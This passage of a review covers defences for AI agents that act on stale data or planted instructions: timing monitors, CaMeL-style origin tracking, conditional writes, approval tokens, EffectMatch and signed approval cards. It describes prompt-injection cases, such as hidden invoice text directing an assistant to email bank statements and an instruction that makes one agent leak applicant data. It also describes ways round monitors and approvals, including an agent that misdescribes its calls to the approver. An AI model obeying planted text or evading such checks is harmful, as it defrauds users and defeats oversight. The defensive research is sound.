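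The researchers added the monitors to OpenAI's sample computer-use agent and ran each of the fourteen DynWeb cases ten times. A case counted as a failure if the agent went wrong in any run. The agent failed every case without the monitors and none with them. Warning the agent about page updates in the system prompt made no measurable difference, because the model still chose its action from an old view of the page. The monitors added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, a tiny fraction of the model's reasoning time.

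These results measure wrong actions, not finished tasks. If a one-time password expires while the model is planning, the monitor can stop the agent from submitting it, but the user still isn't logged in. On a page where share prices change every few seconds, the monitor would presumably stop a slow agent nearly every time. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates, such as a new advertisement, can cause unnecessary pauses, but they did not measure how often this happens.

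The monitors also detect only changes that reach the page. If somebody edits the payee record on the server while the assistant's page still displays the old account number, the monitors record nothing. Kadu and colleagues tested silent changes of this kind to a clinic appointment and an insurance limit. Catching such a change requires looking up the value again at its source.

### How much a shorter window helps

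For accidental changes, a simple formula gives the benefit of a shorter window. If relevant changes happen at random, at a steady rate and independently of the agent, the chance of at least one during the window is

1 − exp(−rate × window)

Suppose a page has one relevant change a minute on average. If an agent acts 10 seconds after checking, the chance of a relevant change in between is 1 − exp(−10/60), or about 15%. Jiang and colleagues measured about 0.13 seconds between their last check and the click, which would cut the chance to about 0.2%.

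The same formula can estimate needless stops if the rate includes every change that the monitor records. On a page that loads a new advertisement every 20 seconds on average, the monitor would interrupt 39% of ten-second planning steps. A task with ten such steps would finish without an interruption less than 1% of the time. A narrower check would avoid most of these interruptions, but somebody has to write a suitable condition for each kind of action. The safety predicate that Zheng and colleagues proposed would test only whether the ticket still costs at most $600, so a new advertisement would not stop the agent.

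The formula fails when an adversary controls the timing. A page that changes once a year on average can still change during the agent's ten seconds of planning if its owner chooses that moment, as the researchers did in DynWeb.

With the monitor running, an attacker has to make the change during the 0.13-second gap instead. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues model an attacker who knows only that planning takes between *a* and *b* seconds, with every duration equally likely. If the gap lasts *w* seconds, a single change succeeds with probability at most *w*/(*b* − *a*). For planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, this limit is 0.13/5, or 2.6%.

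The measured rate was about ten times lower. Over 1,000 attempts, changing the page at a fixed 13 seconds succeeded twice, and changing it at a random moment between 10 and 15 seconds succeeded three times. The researchers note that real planning times don't follow the model exactly, which may account for the difference. Even at a rate of 0.2%, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 350 attempts, so the risk accumulates on a busy site.

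Both strategies also relied on guessing when the gap would occur. Jiang and colleagues argue that attackers can't predict this because they can't observe how long planning takes. Dean and Hu relied on random delays in much the same way, until Borisov and colleagues found that an attacker could tell how far the program had got. The 0.2% therefore applies only to attackers who guess, and a better-informed attacker might do better.

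Closing the gap completely would require support from the browser. Jiang and colleagues suggest a single command that makes the browser click only if a specified condition still holds. They also consider having a model judge the outcome after each action. This could stop an error from spreading, but it would come too late to prevent a payment, and the model's judgment could vary from run to run.

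### Weaker results for tool calls

A browser reports changes to a page as they happen, but a mailbox or supplier register may offer nothing similar. Lilienthal and Hong tried to reduce the risk by looking at the agent's plan instead.

Their first method had a model rewrite the user's request before the agent received it, to discourage plans that depend on old information. For example, the rewritten request might tell the agent to confirm the current state just before acting. Vulnerable plans fell only from 55 to 53 out of 66, although no safe plan became vulnerable. The researchers think the requests were too explicit to leave the agent much choice of tools, and that rewriting would help more with open-ended tasks. Their count may also understate the benefit. A plan that rereads the register just before paying still contains a check followed by a dependent action, so it presumably still counts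 as vulnerable, even though its window is shorter.

In their second method, State Integrity Monitoring, GPT-4o first reads the tool descriptions and labels each pair of tools that could form a check and an action that depends on it. A monitor then follows the agent's calls and halts any call that would complete one of these pairs. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those the agent planned itself. The researchers attribute the missed sequences to a lack of context, since the monitor had only the tool descriptions, while the people who labelled the tasks also considered the user's request and the agent's plan.

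Raising the detection rate would also cause more unnecessary halts, because the monitor looks for a risky order of calls and doesn't check whether anything has changed. If it detected and halted every such sequence, it would interrupt 56 of the 66 reference tasks even if nobody had changed a record. Lilienthal and Hong's full design avoids some of these halts by merging the two calls into one.

### Why fresh data does not reveal a planted instruction

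Re-validation detects what has changed since the first check, but a deferred instruction can work without any such change. The hidden text in the printing firm's invoice is the same at eleven o'clock as at ten, and the supplier register is correct both times. If the text tells the assistant to email the company's bank statements to a stranger, a fresh lookup will confirm that the statements are current. Rereading the invoice would only expose the model to the hidden text again.

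A check that could catch this has to establish who asked for the action and where each of its arguments came from. The best-known system for doing so is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced at Google DeepMind in 2025. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to divide the work between two models, one that plans and one that reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts fit together. For the invoice, the process would run roughly as follows:

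1. A privileged model receives the bookkeeper's request, but not the invoice. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount, looks up the firm's account in the register and sends the payment.
2. A separate interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs the amount, a quarantined model reads the invoice and returns it. This model has no tools.
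4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code inspects the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

The hidden text can't add an email step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before anything read the invoice. The text could still make the quarantined model return a false value, which is why CaMeL also needs the tags and policies. A policy could require the account number to come from the register, and block the payment if the number came from the invoice.

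### Following origin through several steps

Tags are useful only if they stay attached to values through each step of the work. Nikolaou and colleagues rank values from most to least trusted: text written into the program, details from the user's request, results from outside tools, and anything the quarantined model produces. A value computed from several others takes the rank of the least trusted one. If the program combines the bookkeeper's wording with a detail the quarantined model extracted, the whole message gets the lowest rank.

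This rule doesn't estimate how much the invoice influenced the message, which would be hard to do. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that conventional tracking tools follow data through a program's memory, whereas an agent may paraphrase a hostile document or let it influence which tool to call next. The paper's system, NeuroTaint, tries to reconstruct such influence afterward, so it is suited to audits and doesn't block calls. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) includes two other systems with similar aims. Fides labels values for secrecy and trustworthiness while the agent runs, and Agent-Sentry tracks whether untrusted sources have influenced sensitive arguments.

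Tracking can miss something even inside an ordinary program. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a gap in how CaMeL handles branches. If a program skips a step because of a protected value, the variable that step would have changed keeps its old content. That unchanged content reveals something about the protected value, but CaMeL doesn't tag it, because it tags only the variables that the program changes. The researchers built a language for agents to rule out this kind of error, and gave a computer-checked proof of its guarantees.

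CaMeLoT, built by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check at the start of the process, before any tool runs. It converts the privileged model's program into a map of every route the program could take, then tests the map against rules. For example, a rule might require every route to pass through the register before reaching the payment. If a route breaks a rule, the software returns that route to the model so it can repair its plan. The map allows loops to repeat any number of times, so the check may reject some safe plans. The check also can't test values that become known only while the program runs, so it leaves those to CaMeL's policies.

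### Security gained and usefulness lost

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Three studies from 2026 found a larger drop in task performance.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL's separation of planning from reading without any policies. They built teams of agents from each of five models and ran CaMeL on every agent. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On separate industrial maintenance tasks, it reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

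Most of the failures arose because the privileged model has to write its program before seeing any data. If an email says the invoice is in a shared folder, an ordinary agent can open the folder, but an agent running CaMeL can do so only if its program already allowed for that.

For GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, this looks like a poor trade, since attacks succeeded in only 0.0% and 1.5% of tests without CaMeL. But Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's zero may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. The benchmark also didn't include instructions that wait for another user message, and Szczepaniak and colleagues found that some models often follow deferred instructions even though they reliably refuse immediate ones.

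Garby and colleagues measured how much the policies reduced task completion by running CaMeL on sixteen banking tasks from AgentDojo, three times each. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs with the policies off and 18 with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, the number fell from 34 to 18. Across both models, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs without the policies and in none of 588 with them. The policies had few attacks left to stop because, in about two-thirds of the task and attack combinations, the attack needed a step that the user's task would never include.

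Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, used harder attacks, which change a detail of the task the user requested. In one case, an agent has to settle a refund, and the order record authorizes $899.99. The buyer's evidence claims that the correct amount is $1,074.99. The researchers tested several defences on 90 such cases with five models:

| Defence | What it does | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
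|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| DRIFT, filter only | Removes suspicious text from tool results | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, complete | Also compares calls with a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| ARGUS | Checks whether acceptable evidence supports the call | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| Progent | Enforces rules that a model writes for the task | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | Checks the origin of important arguments | 1.3% | 13.3% |

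CaMeL's 1.3% is hard to interpret, because an agent that completes so few harmless tasks may rarely reach a harmful call. Progent and DRIFT's plan checks blocked few harmful calls because the agent was supposed to issue a refund anyway, and only the amount was wrong. DRIFT's filter had the smallest downside, but it worked much better against text that named the attacker's goal than against false statements of fact. Attacks that named the goal still succeeded 2.4% of the time, compared with 12.1% for false claims about the current situation.

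These cases also show a limit of origin tracking. A buyer's statement can establish what the buyer wants but not what the platform owes. Likewise, an invoice can set its own invoice number but shouldn't set the account that the company pays. The tag "from the invoice" would be accurate for both values, so somebody still has to decide which source may set which argument. Zhang and colleagues had to write such policies for CaMeL themselves, and they label trust separately for each field of a tool's result.

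### When a later message seems to authorize the action

Google's early protection for Gemini lapsed after one turn. Origin tracking avoids this mistake if it applies to the conversation as well as to individual values.

In Garby and colleagues' language, a conversation carries the labels of all the messages in it:

L(conversation) = L(*m*₁) ∪ L(*m*₂) ∪ … ∪ L(*m*ₙ)

Here L is a set of labels, *m*₁ to *m*ₙ are the messages, and ∪ combines the sets. Suppose the invoice is labeled "untrusted" and the bookkeeper's next message has no label. Her message doesn't remove "untrusted" from the combined set, so the model's reply and any tool call in it are still untrusted. The payment tool can refuse the call even if it looks natural after her message.

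Applying this to a whole conversation would make an email assistant nearly useless, since almost everything it did after opening its first email would be untrusted. The language therefore lets a program read the email in a temporary copy of the conversation and then discard the copy. Only the value that the program brings back to the main conversation is labeled untrusted.

Keeping the main conversation clean can make later instructions ambiguous. If the bookkeeper writes "yes, pay that one", a planning model that has never seen the assistant's earlier answer may not know which invoice she means. But if the software shows it that answer, the answer may include text from the invoice. Peters-Gill and colleagues similarly warn that when agents call one another, earlier exchanges may contain material derived from untrusted data, and they say developers should keep that material out of later requests.

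The researchers demonstrated the danger with three agents, each running CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the applicant database contained a planted instruction. The first two agents followed their programs correctly. One of them then included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Their remedy sends the request and the data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any request that contains material from a tool. This cut the average attack success rate from 0.2% to zero.

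That is the closest of these experiments to a user's later "yes", but the misleading message came from another agent. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested 37 models on prepared conversations that already contained an instruction, for example in a retrieved memory or an earlier tool result. The models followed it in 45.2% of trials, but this figure depends heavily on the small number of conversations used. When the researchers removed all unsigned content, the remaining attacks worked only through the parts of the conversation the researchers had kept.

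Software can also compare the action with the user's own words. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a rule for browser agents that flags any committing action, such as deleting an account, if the user didn't ask for one. A request to summarize some reviews would not justify a deletion, even if text on the page called for it. Such a rule might work well against deferred instructions triggered by a routine closing remark, because a user who says "thanks" isn't asking for a payment. It would help less if the bookkeeper had just told the assistant to pay something.

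The hardest case is when a user delegates the decision to a document. Garby and colleagues built an agent in their language that resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read the same file and follow its payment instructions. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, but every tag was accurate and the user had authorized the agent to follow the file.

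The agent could make the payment because the language has an "endorse" command, which lets a program accept a particular untrusted value as trusted. Without this command, the agent blocked the attack but completed fewer legitimate tasks, falling from 36 to 30 of 48 runs with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. The agent decides what to endorse when it writes its program, before it reads any real data, so the attacker cannot influence that decision. However, the endorsement then covers whatever account and amount the file contains when the agent opens it.

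## Authorizing one exact action, once

An approval to follow the instructions in a file leaves the account and the amount open until the agent reads that file. A stricter approval would cover only one payment of a specified amount to a specified account. Developers often call this kind of authorization "atomic", but they use the word for four different properties, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

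| Property | For the invoice | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact content | The approval names the account and the amount | The agent gets approval for one payment and sends another |
| Stated condition | The approval holds only while the supplier's record is unchanged | The money goes to an account the firm has closed |
| Single use | The approval pays for one transfer | A retry pays the firm twice |
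| Indivisible check and action | Nothing can change between the last check and the payment | Somebody edits the record just after the check |

Only the last of these is atomic in the operating-system sense. Kodathala and colleagues cite European rules from 2018 that require banks to tie the code authorizing a remote payment to the amount and payee the payer sees, so that changing either one voids the code. An ordinary one-time code works only once but doesn't specify what it approves. In the researchers' simulations, an agent that changed the details of a call after the user had entered such a code succeeded every time.

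### Conditional writes

A conditional write sends the condition and the change to the database in one request. Suppose each invoice is a record that includes the account to pay, and every edit raises the record's version number by one:

```
read invoice 208
    -> 850 euros, account A, status "unpaid", version 17

(the bookkeeper approves)

update invoice 208
    set    status = "release payment", version = 18
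    where  version = 17

if one record changed:   add the payment to tonight's bank run
if no record changed:    read the invoice again and ask again
```

If somebody changes the account to B while the bookkeeper is deciding, the version becomes 18. The update then finds no invoice 208 at version 17, so it changes nothing. The database compares the version and makes the change in one step, so no edit can happen in between. A second copy of the same update also fails, because the first has already raised the version.

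The protection covers only the update. If the bank run reads the account number from the invoice that night, somebody could still change the number after the release. To prevent that, the company would have to block edits to released invoices or copy the account number into a payment order as part of the same update.

Many systems offer something similar. According to *S-Bus* (2026), the web's HTTP protocol has done so since 1999. A server labels each version of a resource with a tag, the client returns the tag with its change, and the server rejects the change if the tag is out of date. Zheng and colleagues list equivalents in Amazon's DynamoDB and in Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines. The HTTP method covers one resource at a time and relies on the client to keep track of what it read. If a payment depends on both the invoice and the supplier register, checking the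 invoice's tag doesn't detect a change to the register. *S-Bus* therefore records what each agent has fetched and cancels a write if a related item the agent read has since changed.

Zheng and colleagues tested conditional writes on the PostgreSQL database while a second program changed the data at the worst possible moment. When the software checked the record and then wrote to it separately, 45.5% of 3,520 writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check. These seem to be all the cases in which the change was dangerous. With conditional writes, none were unsafe. The typical write took 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds.

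A condition that required an unchanged version blocked 80% of 1,600 writes after harmless changes. Testing only the safety predicate blocked none of them, and safe completions rose from 38.1% to 74.4% of all scripted attempts. But a predicate protects only against the dangers it covers, and all five of the other dangers the researchers tested got through.

The harness also has to take the version number from its own record of the read, not from the model's request. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write; when they used the harness's record, none did. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its requests. If the record had since reached the number the model wrote, the check passed.

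### Joining two calls into one

Lilienthal and Hong changed the tools instead of the database. Their Tool Fuser combines a check and the action that depends on it into one tool. This cut the average window between the two in Slack from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. If changes are rare and happen at random times, the chance of one landing in the window would fall by a factor of about 24.

Joining two calls doesn't lock the record they use, although Lilienthal and Hong describe the joined tool as atomic. Another program can still edit the record during the remaining 0.07 seconds, much as another process can run between access() and open(). Joining also removes a chance to notice a problem. If one tool looks up the printing firm's account and immediately pays it, the model can't compare that account with the one on the invoice. A developer could address both weaknesses by putting a conditional write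 inside the joined tool that succeeds only if the account number matches the expected one.

When the Tool Fuser was combined with rewritten prompts and a monitor for risky sequences of calls, the share of runs with a possible flaw fell from 12% to 8%. If each of the 66 tasks ran once, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, which could easily be chance. The drop in the average window between check and action, from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, is the firmer result.

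### Approval Token

A harness can also make the approval itself harder to reuse. Wang built a prototype called Approval Token for Claude Code, which ties an approval to seven fields:

- the person who granted it
- the agent
- the session
- the tool
- the arguments
- the scope, meaning the approved command or pattern of commands
- the expiry time

One program combines these fields with a secret key to produce a code, which it stores without passing it to the agent. Before each shell command or web request, a second program checks that the call fits an approved scope and recomputes the code from the call's details. It denies the call if it finds no matching stored code.

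Wang tested the idea by passing the recorded tool calls from 118 earlier runs through this check, without running the model again:

| What went wrong | Runs | Failure rate without the token | Failure rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second agent used the first agent's approval | 19 | 95% | 0% |
| An approval marked as coming from an earlier session still applied | 20 | 100% | 0% |
| An approved test command read another file | 20 | 100% | 100% |
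| A project's hook added notes to an approved commit | 20 | 45% | 40% |
| The description left out the affected file | 20 | 10% | 10% |
| The agent tried a tool the user hadn't approved | 19 | 0% | 0% |

The check blocked the call in all six further live runs, three for each of the failures in the first two rows. For the session test, Wang filled in an invented earlier session because Claude Code doesn't record which session a lasting approval came from. The test shows that the check detects a mismatch, but Wang never carried a real approval from one session into another.

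The token barely reduced the unwanted commits because the agent sent exactly the command the developer had approved. All seven fields matched, and a hook script added the extra notes afterwards. In one live run, the check correctly allowed the approved commit and the hook added the notes as before. The drop from 45% to 40% comes from a single run, in which the agent had attached a status command to the approved text.

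The token also lacks several of the four properties. Its fields set an expiry time but no limit on the number of uses, and they don't describe the state of the project. When an approval covers a pattern of commands, the arguments field contains the pattern instead of the exact command. The scheme depends on keeping the key secret, but in the prototype the agent's user account could read the file that contained it. Wang did not test whether an agent would find the key.

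Blocking a second agent is also a drawback when the user wanted that agent to do the work. None of the six live runs finished its task, though partly because the instructions ruled out other ways of doing it. A user who wants to delegate would need to approve the second agent separately.

### Comparing the result with what the user approved

Catching the unwanted commit requires a comparison between what the command did and what the developer expected. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, make this comparison with a system called EffectMatch, which works best with databases. In their example, an agent has to mark invoice 4711 as paid:

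1. The application states the expected result in advance: invoice 4711 changes from "pending" to "paid", and nothing else changes.
2. EffectMatch ties this approval to the current state of the task and to one execution, then marks it as used. If the company has blocklisted the vendor since the approval, the process stops here.
3. It confirms that it can observe or block every route by which the command could make a lasting change.
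4. It runs the command inside a database transaction and keeps the transaction open.
5. It lists all the changes, including any made by triggers, which here means scripts that the database runs automatically when data changes.
6. If the list matches the expected result, EffectMatch makes the changes permanent. If a trigger has also added a notification, it undoes both changes.
7. It saves the decision, so that later steps don't treat a rejected update as a success.

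Within the database, this provides all four properties. EffectMatch locks the relevant tables while the transaction is open. Joining two tool calls would not lock them. The bookkeeper approves the action before the transaction begins, so other users don't have to wait while she decides.

The researchers wrote the expected results by hand for twelve tasks in shopping, customer support and travel, then introduced faults such as a missing change or a wrong value. EffectMatch rejected all 117 incorrect results and accepted all 36 results from runs without faults. A simpler safeguard, which cancelled the work whenever a tool reported an error, accepted all 117 incorrect results. On three database tasks, a checker that read only the submitted command missed all 27 incorrect results, while EffectMatch caught them. When the researchers switched off the comparison, EffectMatch accepted all the incorrect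 results in both sets of tasks.

A larger test on 206 tasks also had no incorrect results, but it used a saved copy of an earlier correct run as the expected result. It therefore shows that the comparison works, not that a company could write accurate expectations for 206 kinds of task. The need to write them is probably the approach's main drawback. Somebody other than the agent has to supply the expected result, or the agent would be checking its own work. This is easy for a payment, but a developer who asks an agent to fix a bug usually can't list every change in advance.

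EffectMatch adds little delay, with a median of about 1 millisecond across 18 tasks. On PostgreSQL, checking the possible routes for changes raised the median from 13 to 29 milliseconds. The company has to trust the EffectMatch software, its keys, the channel through which approvals arrive and the components that observe changes. Administrators must also not change the relevant database settings while an action is running. The researchers introduced the faults themselves, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of how EffectMatch would perform against an attacker who studies the system and looks for a route it doesn't cover.

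### Using up the right to send

A bank transfer leaves the company's database, so the company can't hold it open for inspection. Majid (2026), in *HGC*, proposes a set of rules for actions of this kind. HGC stands for Host Governance Contract. The host is software under the organization's control that carries out an agent's requests, and it keeps the records of approvals and actions even if the organization switches to another AI provider. A payment would go through these steps:

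1. The agent proposes the payment, and the host fixes its exact content.
2. The host checks the bookkeeper's authority and any approval that the company requires, then allows the payment, denies it or waits.
3. If it allows the payment, it records a right to send this request once.
4. Immediately before sending, it checks the authority and the approval again, and looks for unresolved payments that might conflict with this one.
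5. It permanently marks the right as used, then sends the request.

If the agent changes the amount or the recipient after the approval, the host needs a new decision. Majid has the host mark the right as used before it sends the payment, because a host that sent the payment first and crashed before marking the right might pay again after restarting. A crash between the two steps can still leave the right used and the payment unsent, which is inconvenient but doesn't cause a second payment.

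These protections assume that every relevant action passes through the host, that nobody can secretly alter or roll back its records, and that the mark on a used right survives a crash. An agent with its own copy of the bank credentials could bypass the host. *HGC* gives outline proofs and proposes 13 tests, but Majid has not yet built or measured the system. Nobody knows how much it would slow an agent down or how often it would block useful work.

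### Showing the user the actual call

An exact approval is of little use if the agent misdescribed the action. Kodathala and colleagues therefore built ASU (Agent Step-Up), which lets the user approve the call itself instead of the agent's description:

1. The agent sends its call to a gateway on a separate machine.
2. The gateway creates an approval card from the call, listing every recipient. It puts the agent's explanation in a collapsed box labelled as untrusted.
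3. The user approves on a phone, which signs a digest of the call. A digest is a short code that changes if any detail changes.
4. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs its own stored copy of the call. If the agent resubmits the call with different arguments, the gateway refuses.

This stopped attacks made after the approval. In simulations, changing a call or replaying an old approval always worked when the approval wasn't tied to a particular call, and never worked against ASU. The researchers also ran 609 combinations of AgentDojo tasks and injected goals in which the agent lied about what it was doing. With a card written by the agent, 54% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 3% for ASU. The attacks that succeeded against ASU all used actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

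These figures assume an approver who compares the card with the task. For a simulated approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, ASU did no better than the agent's own card, at 54%. Removing the explanation cut the rate to 5%. For the 15 language models that acted as approvers, removing it made almost no difference.

With the more informative card, those models also refused 16% of harmless requests, compared with none when they had only the agent's description. Placeholder text in the test messages caused most of these refusals, and without those refusals the rate would have been about 2%. On harmless AgentDojo tasks, ASU asked for approval an average of 0.75 times per task. Preparing a request and verifying an approval each took about 3.5 milliseconds, not counting network time or the user's thinking time.

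Kodathala and colleagues also produced a computer-checked proof that ASU runs only what the user approved. The proof assumes that the user decides from the card and not from the explanation, that only the phone's owner can register it, and that the page displaying the card has not been compromised. When they dropped any one of these assumptions, the proof software found an attack. In tests that never tampered with the display on the agent's own machine, a card shown there worked as well as one on the phone. The phone would matter if an attacker controlled the machine, or if the company later had to prove who approved a payment.

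*The Verifiable Action Card* describes a similar design for browser agents. The design takes the recipient, amount and destination from the form the browser is about to submit, and ignores the button's label, which the website controls. The browser displays these details on a card in its own interface, outside the web page, and refuses the action unless the user accepts. Just before submitting, it checks that the action is still the one the user approved, in case the page changed the form while the user was reading the card.

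The researchers tested the card in 24 scenarios with five open models and a simulated user. Depending on the model, 68% to 100% of attacks succeeded without the card, and none succeeded with it. (The paper's introduction gives the range as 80% to 100%.) Agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks. The card blocked no legitimate action, so the agents themselves presumably caused the other failures. The design relies on the user's computer and browser being trustworthy, and it can show only what the form sends, not what the website's server will do with it.

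For the designs that control how an action runs, the four properties work out as follows:

| Design | Exact content | Stated condition | Single use | Check and action in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional write | Only what the condition covers | Yes | If the write raises the version | Within one database |
| Joined tools | No | No | No | No |
| Approval Token | For exact commands, not patterns | No | No | No |
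| EffectMatch | Yes, as an expected result | Yes | Yes | In a database it controls |
| HGC (not yet built) | Yes | Yes | One send | No |
| ASU | Yes | Expiry time only | Yes, unless the user allows similar calls | No |

Of the cases in the table, ASU is weakest against the altered payee record. If the payment tool accepts only a supplier's name, the account linked to that name can still change before the gateway runs the call.

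### Services that cannot check a condition

If the bank accepts only an account number and an amount, it can't make the payment depend on the company's supplier register. No software on the company's side can combine the check and the payment into one step, for much the same reason that Dean and Hu's programs couldn't make access() safe.

EffectMatch handles outside services in three ways, depending on what each service supports. Some services let it hold a change for inspection, for example by saving a draft and publishing it later. Others can't hold changes, but they recognize repeated requests and accept them only through EffectMatch, so it can at least write each request itself from the approved details. For the rest, it restricts the requests that pass through it and inspects whatever evidence is available afterwards.

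Checking afterwards limits the damage but doesn't undo it. The researchers edited issues on GitHub and had EffectMatch read them back. It detected all 40 cases in which somebody else had changed the title and stopped the work that depended on them, but the wrong titles remained. Checking afterwards wouldn't reverse a wrong payment either, so a company would be better protected by a bank that lets it prepare a transfer and release it separately. Its software could then check the account number before releasing the money.

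### When nobody knows whether the payment went through

If the connection fails after the assistant sends the payment but before the bank replies, the bank may have paid the firm or may never have received the request. *CoAgent* (2026) explains that whether a request is safe to resend depends on what repeating the action does. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" twice leaves one paid invoice, but creating a payment twice creates two payments.

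One remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller attaches to a request so that the service can recognize a repeat and ignore it. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) requires these keys for tools that change data. A key helps only if the retry carries the same key as the original request. An agent that starts the task again, or a different agent that takes over after a crash, may give the same payment a new key.

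Majid's host therefore blocks other actions that might duplicate the uncertain payment or depend on it. By default, it blocks every controlled action in the same task until somebody finds out what happened, for example by looking up the payment at the bank. The block applies even if a new agent proposes the payment under another identifier. The host can't detect a duplicate from an unrelated task, and sending one request doesn't guarantee one payment, because the bank's systems could process the request twice.

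This caution can delay work that was done correctly. In one EffectMatch test, the researchers stopped the software after it had saved a correct result but before it had recorded the success. All 90 runs had the right data, but EffectMatch would not continue any of them until someone resolved the uncertainty. For a payment, the delay seems better than the risk of paying twice, but a company would need someone available to investigate these cases.

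The record of used approvals also has to survive when the harness restores an earlier saved state. Kodathala and colleagues found five approval mechanisms in agent toolkits where the same approval worked a second time after a restore, because the toolkit kept the record of its use in the state that was rolled back. Of the eight mechanisms they could test for exact content, four let somebody else change the call after the user had approved it. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit refused a call that had changed after approval, so developers can already use this technique.

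### When the user approves the wrong thing

A system with all four properties will carry out a mistaken approval just as exactly as a correct one. If a forged invoice gives the attacker's account number and the bookkeeper approves it, EffectMatch will confirm that the approved change took place, and ASU will keep a signed record that she agreed. Majid acknowledges that a precise record can't prevent a rushed decision.

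None of these studies tested real people as approvers. People did make the decisions in Anthropic's experiment, and they approved 86% of the dangerous commands that appeared in the permission prompt, so an accurate display may help people much less than it helped the language models. In Kodathala and colleagues' own simulations, an agent that kept sending requests to an approver who sometimes missed details got a harmful one approved 45% to 60% of the time, even though ASU restricts how many requests an agent can send.

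The option to "allow similar" calls could lower or raise the attack success rate, depending on the approver. In a test where the agent tried to extend an approval to a new recipient, the option cut the rate from 20% to zero for an approver who read the card but sometimes missed a change. For a careless approver who approved 30% of requests without reading them, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later calls. The researchers chose the approvers' error rates, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

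Software can take over some of the checking. ASU warns users about recipients they have never paid before, which might prompt the bookkeeper to look more closely at a forged invoice in a familiar supplier's name. A policy like CaMeL's could reject an account number taken from the invoice before the bookkeeper sees the request.

An approval step also can't stop payments that don't need approval. When ASU required approval only for payments above a certain amount, an agent could always avoid it by splitting a large payment into small ones. This attack never succeeded once the researchers also limited the total paid within a set period.
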